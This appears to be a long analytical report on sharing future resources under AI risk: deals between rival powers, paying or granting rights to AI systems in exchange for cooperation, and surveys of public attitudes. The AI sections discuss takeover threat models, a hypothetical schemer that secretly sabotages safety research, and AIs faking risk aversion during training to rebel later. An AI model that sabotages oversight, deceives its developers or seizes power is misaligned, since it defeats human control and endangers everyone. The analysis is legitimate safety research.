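A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each person would like the others to pay. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would solve this in theory, but one person could then block the project by refusing. If 90% of the signatures are enough, each person can hope to be among the other 10%. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor also consider people who alter their own minds to stop caring about the project, so that nobody asks them to contribute. They conclude that the best method is probably the familiar one, in which voters choose the projects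 and a government taxes everyone to pay for them.

This only works if people put more into doing good when the same resources achieve more, and Forethought admits that people today mostly don't. They tend to give away a fixed part of their income, even when they learn that some charities achieve far more per dollar than others. People might also agree on the wrong project, such as punishing wrongdoers much too harshly. But for parties with roughly linear values, this approach seems a more promising way to make sharing worthwhile than searching for something that fully satisfies two very different views at once.

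### Settling the shares early

In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse argues that some agreements about the future's resources are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out.

His main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each has 10 units of resources now and an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both sides value every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to each as a certain 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000. But a side that values every additional unit equally would gain nothing from the deal, since the gamble also gives it about 5,000 units on average (own arithmetic).

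The benefit of such a deal shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer. At even odds, the two sides together need only 200 of the 10,000 units to be as well off as they would be without one, which leaves 98% of the total as a gain to divide. When one side has a 90% chance of winning, the gain is 60% of the total, and at 99% it is about 9%. Waiting to learn more reduces the gain on average, even if one side is already ahead.

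Individuals could make similar agreements about how much there will be to share. Suppose Annie and Bob will each get 100 units in a good case or 10 in a bad one, and the two cases are equally likely. Annie has linear values and Bob is cautious. If he promises her 30 units in the good case and she promises him 8 in the bad one, her average rises from 55 to 66. His prospects become worth as much to him as a certain 35.5 units, up from 31.6.

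The most serious objection is that people would make permanent decisions before they understand them. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small number of insiders became extremely rich.

Someone could make the same mistake about their own values. Suppose a person believes s^0.1 describes what they want and sells 90% of their claim on the future, expecting to lose about a fifth of its value. If they later decide their values are linear, they will have lost 90% of the value (own arithmetic). By then they may be unable to earn it back, because AI will do most of the work.

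Agreements to share the future are also hard to enforce. No higher authority can make the United States and China keep their promises, and once either is sure it could take everything, it has a strong reason to break its word. Courts might refuse to enforce private agreements about income that doesn't exist yet.

Moorhouse suggests several safeguards. For example, society could forbid anyone from staking more than about 10% of their eventual claim, or the parties could agree to cancel the deal if a wiser future AI system judges that it was foolish when they made it. Countries could also set an expiry date or divide only certain kinds of resources. He thinks allowing some early agreements would be much better than allowing none, and he is most enthusiastic about sharing between great powers.

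The 10% limit would do much to protect individuals, but it can't protect a country that agrees to an even split with its rival, the deal Moorhouse likes best. For that country, the case for acting early rests mostly on the fear of losing everything and on how likely that is.

### Futures too bad to share

Most of the arguments for sharing so far assume that the recipients would do little harm. But a permanent tyranny might use its share of the future to keep vast numbers of people in misery, with no prospect of revolt or escape. In the opening example, a society gave up a tenth of its future to halve a 20% risk, and came out slightly ahead. With linear values, the trade is no longer worthwhile if the recipient's use of that tenth is even 11% as bad as the society's own use would have been good. Someone with the satiable function could tolerate a recipient about nine times worse, but not one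 that does more harm with the tenth than they would have done good with it (own arithmetic).

It also matters what the tyranny would get without a deal. If it has a 30% chance of taking over everything, then conceding 20% of the future lowers its expected share from 30% to 20% (own arithmetic). For someone who thinks that twice as much tyranny is twice as bad, the deal is then an improvement however terrible the tyranny is. Its being very bad is a reason to bargain hard over its share, but not to refuse every offer.

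Some people won't accept this reasoning, and they aren't obviously wrong. They may think a small permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as a large one, so a deal that guarantees a small one is worse than a gamble that may avoid tyranny altogether. They may also believe that nobody has the right to hand other people over to a cruel regime, whatever everyone else gets in return. Ord allows for such limits, since a moral trade can't require someone to do what their own morality forbids. A tyranny also might not be satisfied with its 20%, and could use that share to prepare for war or to threaten people outside its borders by harming those inside.

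Conditions could make such a bargain easier to accept. Moorhouse suggests that an agreement on ownership could also restrict how people use what they own, for instance by forbidding weapons or serious abuses. A right to leave would also help. But a regime that survives by stopping its people from leaving may refuse those terms, and even if it agreed, outsiders would need a way to check that it complied.

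## Should AI systems be offered a share in return for cooperation?

People could also offer a share of the future to the AI system that poses the danger. If a misaligned AI pursues its goal openly, people will retrain it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to seize power, even if it will probably fail. Promising it a reward for cooperating would give it something to lose if it rebelled and failed.

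In Forethought's example, a paperclip-making AI with linear values sees a 50% chance of taking over. Rebelling would get it half the universe on average, so it wants more than half in return for cooperating. This assumes the AI is certain that people will hand over its share. If it sees only a 51% chance of that, it will want at least 98% of the universe (own arithmetic).

People with linear values shouldn't agree to offer an AI a share of the future in return for cooperation. If they and the AI agree that a rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding, removing that risk is worth at most half of the future to them, and half is what the AI expects to get by rebelling. Even slight distrust then makes a deal impossible, unless fighting would destroy a lot or the two sides want some of the same things.

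An AI with satiable values would settle for much less if it trusted people. An AI that values a share s of the universe at s^0.1 would accept 0.1% if it were certain to get it, but would want 82% if it saw only a 51% chance of getting it (own arithmetic). Mild satiability therefore doesn't make a small offer acceptable when trust is low.

Forethought recommends a much stronger kind of risk aversion. Its example is an AI that gets 1 − e^(−0.01w) units of value from a wealth of w dollars. The first $100 gives it 0.63 units, $400 gives it 0.98, and even the whole universe gives it no more than 1. Rebelling with a 50% chance of success is worth 0.5 to this AI. A payment of about $394 is worth slightly more, even if the AI thinks it is only 51% likely to arrive. If the AI discounts the future by 10% a year, about 10 cents a day would be worth the same to it as that lump sum.

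In general, if the AI estimates its chance of taking over as t and its chance of being paid as h, people must offer it at least 100 × ln(h/(h − t)) dollars.

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Chance that people pay | Demand with linear values | Demand with Forethought's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 2% of the universe | $2 |
| 10% | 51% | 20% | $22 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% | $394 |
| 50% | 90% | 56% | $82 |
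| 90% | 99% | 91% | $240 |
| 95% | 90% | no offer is enough | no offer is enough |

*Smallest offer that prevents a rebellion, with both chances as the AI sees them (own arithmetic).*

As the last row shows, payment can't secure the cooperation of an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid. Forethought accepts this, and hopes people can pay less powerful systems to help make the most powerful ones safe.

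### Training an AI to want little

An AI is *risk-averse* if it prefers a certain gain to a gamble with a higher average gain, for example $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Forethought sees training AIs to be risk-averse as a backup in case companies fail to give them the right goals.

The main argument for teaching an AI to be risk-averse is that this is easier than teaching it to follow instructions. A company that wants its AI to follow instructions has to teach exactly that goal, which can mean judging whether a million lines of code do what someone asked. To teach risk aversion, it can offer the AI small real gambles and calculate which choice is correct. The AI can even keep a goal the company didn't intend, such as making paperclips, as long as it won't gamble everything to achieve it.

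The degree of risk aversion needn't be exact either. An AI ten thousand times less risk-averse than the example would want about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for very capable work. But an AI can also be too risk-averse. One about seven times more risk-averse than the example would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a 51% chance of $394 (own arithmetic).

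Some early evidence suggests that the training works. Forethought cites an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make the language model GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. In Forethought's own first experiments, caution that models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. But these models were only answering questions about gambles, and nobody can safely test whether a model would stay cautious if it were in a position to take over the world.

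Critics discussing the proposal online objected that a misaligned AI that understands its training could pretend to be easily satisfied and rebel later. Forethought answers that risk aversion is simple enough to teach early, before the AI can plan such a deception. That is plausible, but it is a guess about the order in which future systems will learn things.

One critic saw an advantage in AI systems that are willing to gamble. A reckless AI might try to take over while it is still weak, and its failure would alarm governments far more than news that an AI had accepted payment in a laboratory. A cautious AI might accept payment, or do nothing, until a takeover was nearly certain to work. A defender replied that even a reckless AI would need perhaps a 1% chance of success before it tried, which is a lot of risk to take for evidence. The critic agreed that cautious systems would probably be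 better overall.

The AI may also be unsure which choice is more cautious. Its developer could take its money away at any time, by mistake or after a change of management, so escaping might look safer. The defender replies that this AI cares almost entirely about its next $400. At $10 a day it will have that money in six weeks, and an escape attempt would put the money at risk. This reply works for an AI that follows the formula closely, but it fails if the AI expects a war in which only the winner keeps anything, because then a small payment buys it nothing.

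Forethought describes a worse case, in which an AI that cares only about human welfare and is extremely averse to bad outcomes might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of something even worse. It therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare.

### Bargaining with weaker systems

A *schemer* is an AI that hides its real aims and acts strategically to advance them. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Redwood Research imagines one called CoCo-Q, which in March 2028 does nearly all the software engineering at an AI company. CoCo-Q wants to control the future but knows it can't, so it mostly does its job and sabotages safety research when it can. The company never finds out. In December it deploys a more capable successor with different aims, and that system eventually takes over. The company and CoCo-Q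 would both have done better by making a deal.

Redwood Research calls an AI system "early" if it has no more than about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. Even if such a system values control in direct proportion to its share of the future, it should accept slightly more than 1% if it fully trusts the offer, or 2% if it thinks there is only a 50% chance the offer will be honored (this report's arithmetic).

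A common enemy can make the bargain attractive to both people and an early AI. Suppose that without a deal, people have a 59% chance of keeping control, a later AI has a 40% chance of taking it, and the early AI has a 1% chance. With the early AI's help, people's chance rises to 80% and the later AI's falls to 20%. In return, people promise the early AI 5% of the future if they keep control. Their own expected share then rises from 59% to 76%, and the early AI's rises from 1% to 4%. Even if the early AI thinks people are only 50% likely to keep their word, its expected share doubles to 2% (own arithmetic).

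The early AI could instead help its successor and hope for a reward, but it would be relying on the successor's gratitude. The successor doesn't exist yet and can't promise anything, whereas people can negotiate now. The early AI could also try to give the successor its own goals, but it would have to work in secret, and its developers have just failed to give the early AI theirs.

In return for payment, the AI might reveal its true aims, stop sabotaging research or point out security weaknesses it has found. Redwood Research suggests the company pay a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The foundation would hold most of the money until society is stable and people can judge whether the AI kept the agreement.

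### Why a deal might fail

Deals with AI systems may achieve too little to be worthwhile. An AI company can offer money and computing time, but it has no authority to give away galaxies, and a government might strongly disapprove of a company negotiating with a system it knows to be hostile. If AI improves fast enough, systems that developers can manage without a deal could be replaced within months by systems that want more than developers can offer. A deal also shifts power from later AI systems to the early one, which would be a mistake if the early one has much worse aims, such as ruling cruelly over other digital minds.

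The AI may also doubt the offer, and with good reason. Developers control what it reads, can train it to believe false things, and may test it with fake offers. The AI can decide to act as if the world is roughly as it seems, since its choices hardly matter if everything it sees is fake, but the offer could be a trick even if the world is real. Even if the offer is real, the AI can't legally own a bank account, and whoever runs the company in ten years may not feel bound by the promise.

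Paying small sums promptly would help, because the AI could see the money arrive and learn that people keep their word. This helps most with an AI that wants little. An AI with linear values would learn almost nothing from a long record of 10-cent daily payments about whether people would hand over a tenth of the universe.

People also have doubts about whether an AI will keep its side of a deal, and these depend on what it agrees to do. If an AI shows that it can hide its reasoning, people can see the evidence at once. If it promises to do honest safety research, they may not know for years whether it did. A promise never to seize power is even harder to check, since an AI that plans to break it will behave well until the last moment. The AI might also behave differently in different settings, so an agreement it makes in one conversation may not guide what it does in another.

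Developers could delay payment until they can judge the AI's work. If that took five years, the cautious AI in Forethought's example would want $633 instead of $394. One critic pointed out that an AI paid for advice that people like will tell them what they want to hear. A defender proposed a basic wage for good conduct and a later bonus if people survive and come to approve of the advice. The bonus would encourage good advice even when nobody can recognise it at first, but only if the AI expects people to recognise it eventually.

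These problems make a bargain with AI systems over the universe look unrealistic for now. Small payments for cooperation people can check immediately avoid most of these problems, and would be worth trying even if they only occasionally exposed a dangerous system.

### Would legal rights make peace pay?

AI systems might also earn their share through ordinary trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the claim that people and misaligned AI systems of roughly human ability face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Attacking first may be the only way to survive if the other side is about to attack, and it removes a rival if the other side is peaceful. So both attack, although both would prefer a lasting peace.

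Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, would give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as companies can. They think a right not to be harmed would achieve little on its own. Property and contracts allow a long series of small exchanges, and an attack would put all the later ones at risk.

Suppose an AI that attacks has an even chance of winning something worth 150 to it, and otherwise gets nothing. Attacking is then worth 75. If the AI can't keep anything it earns, peace is worth nothing to it. If it can trade and gains 10 every year, and it discounts the future by 10% a year, peace is worth about 100 (own arithmetic), which is more than attacking is worth. Trade would also give people a reason not to attack the AI, because they would lose the vaccines or machines it sells them.

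War can break out even when peace would be better for everyone. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein) applies a standard model of war between states to conflict between AI and humans. Suppose the two sides dispute resources worth 100, and fighting would destroy 20. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from war, so both gain from any split that gives each more than 40. But if each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 56, and no split can give both that much (own arithmetic).

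Goldstein thinks such mistakes are especially likely here, because AI systems' abilities are hard to measure. Rapid progress also makes conflict more likely, because an AI that accepts a 30% share today may be strong enough to demand 80% next year, and people who foresee this may prefer to fight now. He suggests limiting how fast AI systems improve, and perhaps giving them territory or a vote. He also says that his model doesn't apply to systems vastly stronger than people, since they would have no reason to bargain.

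### Could AI systems end up owning everything?

The obvious worry about giving AI systems property rights is that they would work better and more cheaply than people and gradually acquire most of the world's wealth. If they start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while people's grows by 5%, they will own half of the total after about 34 years and 99% after about 69 (own arithmetic). People would then have given up nearly the whole future without agreeing to it.

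Salib and Goldstein reply that people could still earn a living even if AI systems were better at every task. For example, an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and has a limited supply of chips could use some of them to run robots that maintain its servers, but it would rather use them to look for primes and pay people to do the maintenance. They also compare people to South Korea, which grew rich by trading with a much richer United States. If people's share of the economy fell to 1% while the economy grew a thousandfold, they would have ten times as much as before (own arithmetic).

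Critics answer that AIs, unlike a country's workers, can be copied by anyone with enough chips. If a new copy can do the maintenance for less than it costs to feed a person, the AI will stop hiring people. AI systems might also outbid people for land and energy. The reply about chips then holds only for a while, and how long depends on what remains scarce. People who own land or shares could do well for longer than people who live on wages, but only if the AI systems keep respecting property rights once they are strong enough to ignore them.

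One critic suggested granting rights only to the first such systems, not to any copies they make, and limiting how much they can own. This would protect people's share but make peace less valuable to an ambitious AI. Forethought's cautious AI would hardly mind such a limit, and its wealth would grow slowly because it would avoid most risky investments. In a talk abstract for the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series*, Salib accepts that these rights are "not a panacea" and considers placing legal duties on AI systems as well.

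### Is it wrong to pay?

Offering an AI a share of the future in return for not attacking partly resembles paying a blackmailer, and a reputation for making such deals may invite more threats, as it does among people. But a blackmailer creates a danger in order to sell its removal, whereas this AI has dangerous aims because its developers made a mistake.

The choice of which systems to pay matters more. Redwood Research thinks it may be right to pay only systems that are scheming and able to help, since others might ask for a deal with nothing to offer. But that would reward disloyal AIs and not loyal ones, and later systems could learn this from their training data. Forethought avoids this problem by proposing to pay AI systems for their service whether or not they are misaligned. Paying loyal systems would also cost little, because they would probably spend the money on things people value.

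Even if every dollar spent on paperclips is wasted, the loss hardly matters at 10 cents a day. But Forethought recommends paying every running copy, and suggests paying many times the minimum to be safe. For a billion copies, the minimum would cost about $37 billion a year, and a hundred times the minimum would cost $3.7 trillion, or about 3% of world output (own arithmetic). That could still be good value if the copies do a large part of the world's work. Giving half the universe to an AI with worthless aims would be a real loss to anyone with linear values. If the AI wanted to create suffering, even a small payment could be wrong, and Redwood Research would rule out deals that require anything people find deeply abhorrent.

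If AI systems have interests that matter morally, people may owe them payment for their work. It may then be wrong to withhold something that would satisfy them and costs a few cents, just to bargain with it. But an AI that gets everything it wants unconditionally has no reason to cooperate. This conflict doesn't arise in Forethought's formula, because the AI's attitude to risk doesn't depend on its wealth. Developers could give the AI money that it keeps even after a failed rebellion, and a further $394 would still buy its cooperation (own arithmetic).

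A harder question is whether developers may train such a being to want so little. Parents who raised a child to be content with 10 cents a day, so that they could have a cheap servant, would wrong the child even if the child never complained. It is reasonable to defend the training on the grounds that developers have to give an AI some attitude to wealth, and that contentment is kinder than an ambition they will never let it fulfil. But this defence doesn't justify keeping nearly all the value of the AI's work. Forethought recommends paying AI systems well above the minimum, partly because they may matter morally.

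## What would the public accept?

Voters could block a long pause or a tax to fund safety research, and they might object even more to giving an AI system a share of the future. Most opinion surveys measure whether people worry about AI or want more regulation, not what they would give up for safety. An Australian survey comes closest to measuring that trade-off.

### A ten-year wait and twenty more years of life

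*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. Of them, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

The ten-year delay removes 0.45 percentage points of risk per year. If the 50-year question offered the same 4.5-point total cut, most people would accept a delay that removed as little as 0.09 points a year (own arithmetic). These answers fit Greenblatt's guess about common-sense values better than Barnett's, which was closer to 1 point. Most people are also willing to wait longer than Bostrom's person-affecting view would recommend. At the world's current death rate, about 7% of people would die during the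 ten years, which is more than the 4.5 points of risk the delay removes (own arithmetic).

A delay is a sacrifice only for people who expect to gain from AI. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), a poll of 3,543 Australians, 65% held the view in the title. People who hold that view may see ten years without advanced AI as no loss, so their support for a delay doesn't show how much they would give up for safety.

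The question about longer lives is more informative because most people want to live longer. In Bostrom's launch-or-never model, someone with 40 years left should accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 33% to gain another 20 years. To refuse a 1% risk, they would have to think a catastrophe was as bad as losing about 2,000 years of life (own arithmetic). Häggström predicted that ordinary people would reject such a gamble, and half of them did. Some may have been thinking of their children or of humanity, and others may have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits.

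The other half did not rule out a 1% risk, yet 94% of the sample expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, so a 1% risk is 300,000 times as high. If the same people answered both questions, more than two-fifths of them expected aviation-level safety but did not rule out a 1% risk (own arithmetic).

People answering the questions about delay also had to suppose that the risk was 5%. Only 25% of Roy Morgan's respondents thought AI presented a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years. Many Australians might therefore support the delay in a survey but oppose a real one because they don't believe the risk is as high as 5%. Noetel, who argues for stricter regulation, doesn't define "catastrophe" in his article. His examples include biological weapons and nuclear strikes, so some respondents may have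 imagined disasters that most people would survive.

### Americans on superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents read a description of AI systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. Of these respondents, 64% thought that developers should not build such systems until they are proven safe and controllable, or should never build them, and only 5% wanted them as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's report on the survey, puts the share who said "never" at 30%. About a third of respondents would therefore accept such systems once they are proven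 safe and controllable (own arithmetic).

Sixty-four percent also supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, but the question included no estimate of how long that might take. A supporter who expects the proof in two years might oppose a pause until 2050.

The survey asked about benefits and risks separately. 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% that possible extinction was a good reason not to. At least 24% must have agreed with both (own arithmetic), but the survey didn't ask them which reason mattered more. 59% also thought that competing with other countries was a good reason to develop it, but the published results don't show how many of them would want a pause if China refused to join.

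Agreeing with a statement in a survey may not mean much. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular option, so at least a few must have supported both.

Americans are much less hostile to AI in general. Two days after that survey closed, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison began asking 2,519 adults about AI, with examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits, while 50% disagreed. Opinion was almost evenly divided on whether it would be irresponsible *not* to create it.

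The answers a survey offers also affect its results. In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), which comes from an Australian campaign for safe AI, the most popular option was a balance between safety and innovation. When the pollsters removed that option, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that survey results in this field depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing.

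### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The 25% in the title are the voters who thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and prioritised AI, so most of the voters who prioritised AI had some other reason (own arithmetic).

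Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. If he is right, a visible accident could create support for a pause that requires sacrifice, but an AI catastrophe might come without any such warning.

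Campaigners have found the same lack of urgency elsewhere. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. They also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children worked best, and messages about existential risk worked worst in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and struggle to imagine a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

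### Is extinction much worse than losing most people?

How much people would give up to prevent extinction should also depend on how bad they think extinction would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied this second question in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or the one between 80% and 100% dying.

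If only the deaths matter, the difference between nobody dying and 80% dying is four times as large as the difference between 80% and 100% dying. Someone who judges the second difference to be greater finds extinction *uniquely bad*, probably because they also count the lives that would follow if the survivors rebuilt.

In a British sample of 1,251 people, only 23% of those who saw the plain version chose that difference. Other groups saw different versions. One was about zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded people to think about the long-term consequences, and a fourth said the survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way".

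| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People working to prevent extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the three outcomes as expected. Schubert and colleagues gave the last two groups only two of the versions.*

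Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what would come afterwards. The American sterility result is weaker evidence for this, because the difference from the plain version could be due to chance. The reminder result is stronger evidence, because the reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries without specifying how good the future would be. Many people seem not to have decided whose lives count, so a survey could get different answers from them before and after a moment's thought.

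People's answers about a wonderful future also fit the earlier arithmetic, in which a better human future made it worth giving up more to keep control. Unless told otherwise, people expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

### What share of the world's income?

For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked 185 Americans what share of global income should go towards reducing extinction risks of all kinds. The median answer was 11%, or more than $11 trillion a year (own arithmetic). That is surprisingly close to the corrected version of Jones's model, which implies spending about 8% of GDP to address a 5% risk. The median respondent also put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%.

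I wouldn't read much into the match. Respondents weren't told how far the risk would fall or asked to pay 11% of their own income. The median respondent also thought the world already spends 2%, so respondents may have meant "several times what we spend now".

Although 63% of the 185 agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, other answers from the same research suggest a much lower priority. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in the first group said extinction would need to be 30% likely this century to deserve first place.

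The researchers also asked people in China some of these questions. The median respondent there thought extinction was 15% likely and would need to be 40% likely to be the top priority. The sample was only 143 people, after 59 others failed an attention check, and the questions weren't specifically about AI. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China are often more positive about AI than Americans or Britons are. That might make a long delay harder to accept there, but few surveys have asked about this.

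Two American experiments tried to change people's priorities. In one, half the participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people, to show how much larger extinction would be. The chance of extinction they required before putting its prevention first fell from 20% to 9.5%, but they still gave it about the same priority relative to issues such as healthcare. In the other, a short course in expected value lowered people's estimates of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, but didn't change their priorities either.

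Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. But on the same scale, the average participant slightly favoured reducing extinction risk in one experiment and slightly favoured everyday issues in the other. The earlier questions in each survey may have influenced people more than the arguments did.

### What do spending and voting reveal?

Economists often trust what people do more than what they say. Barnett argued on this basis that low spending on preventing extinction shows how little people care about the distant future. But people who cared a great deal would also spend little if they didn't believe the danger was real. Better evidence might persuade people who doubt the risk to accept a long delay for the sake of future generations, but a government that imposed one on people who don't care about the distant future would be overruling them.

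Both explanations have some support. Schubert and colleagues think spending may be low partly because people don't find extinction uniquely bad. The other explanation gets some support from Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, which looks at objections to a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and others thought war and pandemics were more realistic threats. Those answers are a few years old, and AI has become far more capable since.

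The voters in Jain's poll who expected extinction but ranked other issues higher don't fit either explanation well. They said they believed in the danger, and even people who don't care about future generations have reason to care about a threat to their own lives. By Jones's figures, avoiding even a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American. Perhaps these voters expected extinction centuries from now, or doubted that any politician could prevent it. They also faced no consequences for calling it "likely" in a poll, so their answers may overstate what they believed.

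Individual spending is even harder to interpret, because a lower risk is a public good. Suppose a billion dollars of research would cut the risk by 1 in 10,000. A $1,000 donation would reduce the donor's own risk by an amount worth a tenth of a cent, while Americans as a whole would gain about $340,000 (own arithmetic, at $10 million per life). Someone could therefore reasonably vote for a tax to fund the research but donate nothing.

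Government spending is better evidence of what voters want, but only if voters know how much governments spend. Someone who thinks the world already spends 2% of its income on preventing extinction has less reason to demand more.

One way to separate the explanations is to change how likely people think the danger is and see whether their priorities change too. The course in expected value accidentally changed people's estimates of the danger, but their priorities stayed the same, which counts against disbelief as the main cause. However, the course also taught people to take unlikely disasters seriously, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Noetel's survey points the other way, since most people accepted a long delay once the question told them the risk. I think disbelief and inattention explain more of the low spending than indifference does, but the evidence is thin.

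### Nobody has asked about shares

No published survey seems to have asked what share of the long-run future people would concede to a rival country or to an AI system. The question would be hard to ask well, because people with satiable values might give away distant galaxies for little in return and care much more about who received them. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 65% of respondents thought the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it.

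The wording of the question would probably affect people's answers at least as much as it did in the experiments on extinction. People might readily give up a tenth of the galaxies that nobody will reach for a million years but refuse to give up a tenth of all the happy lives that will ever exist, even if the two losses were equivalent.

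## When is there a division that every party prefers to racing?

Governments and companies that are already developing advanced AI will compare any offer with what they expect to gain by racing. Suppose two of them race, and the winner takes the whole future unless AI catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If a party has linear values and a chance w of winning, the race is worth w(1 − p) to it on average. An agreement that gives it a share s is worth s(1 − q). It should therefore accept any share of at least:

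w(1 − p) / (1 − q)

Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning and its rival has 20%, and an agreement would cut the risk from 30% to 5%. The leader should accept if it gets at least 59% of the future, and the rival if it gets at least 15%, which leaves 26% to divide (own arithmetic). That 26% is also the break-even share, the most a single owner of the whole future would give up for the same cut in risk. So if rivals with linear values agree about the odds and the danger, any agreement that lowers the risk leaves them something to divide, however uneven their chances are.

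The range doesn't include every division that seems fair. An even split would give the leader 50%, but the leader would do better by racing. The rival might still insist on half, arguing that its people face the same danger. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists different notions of fairness among the reasons intelligent parties can fail to cooperate.

### When the demands add up to more than everything

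Now suppose each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, and both think an agreement would cut the risk only from 10% to 5%. Each side then needs about 66% of the future to prefer the agreement to racing. Those shares add up to 133%, so no division can satisfy both sides (own arithmetic).

For parties with linear values, a deal is possible only if their estimates of their own chances of winning the race add up to no more than (1 − q)/(1 − p), where p is the risk if they race and q is the risk under an agreement. If an agreement cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, the limit is about 106%, so the parties can overestimate their chances by a combined total of only about six percentage points. If it cuts the risk from 30% to 5%, the limit is about 136%. Two companies could then each overestimate their chances by 18 points and still agree, but five could each do so by only about seven (own arithmetic).

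Racing is less tempting if the loser would keep something. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way on everything indefinitely. Suppose two sides each claim a 70% chance of winning, and an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 5%. If the winner takes everything, each side demands at least 52% of the future, so they can't agree. If the loser keeps a fifth of the future, each demands only 46%, so a deal is possible (own arithmetic).

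### Satiable parties, deniers and enemies

A deal also becomes possible if one of the overconfident rivals has satiable values. In the earlier case, each side demanded 66% of the future. If one of them values a share s at s^0.1, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to it. It then accepts any share for which 0.95 × s^0.1 is at least 0.63, which is any share above about 1.6%. The other side still demands 66%, which leaves 32% to divide between them (own arithmetic). The satiable party is as overconfident as before, but it accepts less because a small share gives it most of what it wants and a race might leave it with nothing.

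Forethought considers a deal between the United States and China in which each side values every tenfold increase in its share equally. Both would accept an even split unless one had more than about a 92% chance of winning the race. If the leader's chance were 99%, it would demand at least 91%, and the other side would settle for about 0.01%. The leader may be tempted to wait, because its prospects without a deal improve on average as the outcome becomes clearer. But waiting also shrinks the total gain from a deal, so the weaker side can offer the leader extra to settle now and still benefit.

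Some parties will deny that an agreement makes anyone safer. For them p equals q, whether they think AI is harmless or think disaster is equally likely with or without the agreement, so they demand a share equal to their chance of winning. A rival with a 20% chance then wants 20% instead of 15%, which does little harm to the negotiations. If the leader denies that an agreement adds safety, it wants 80% instead of 59%, and only 5% is left to divide (own arithmetic).

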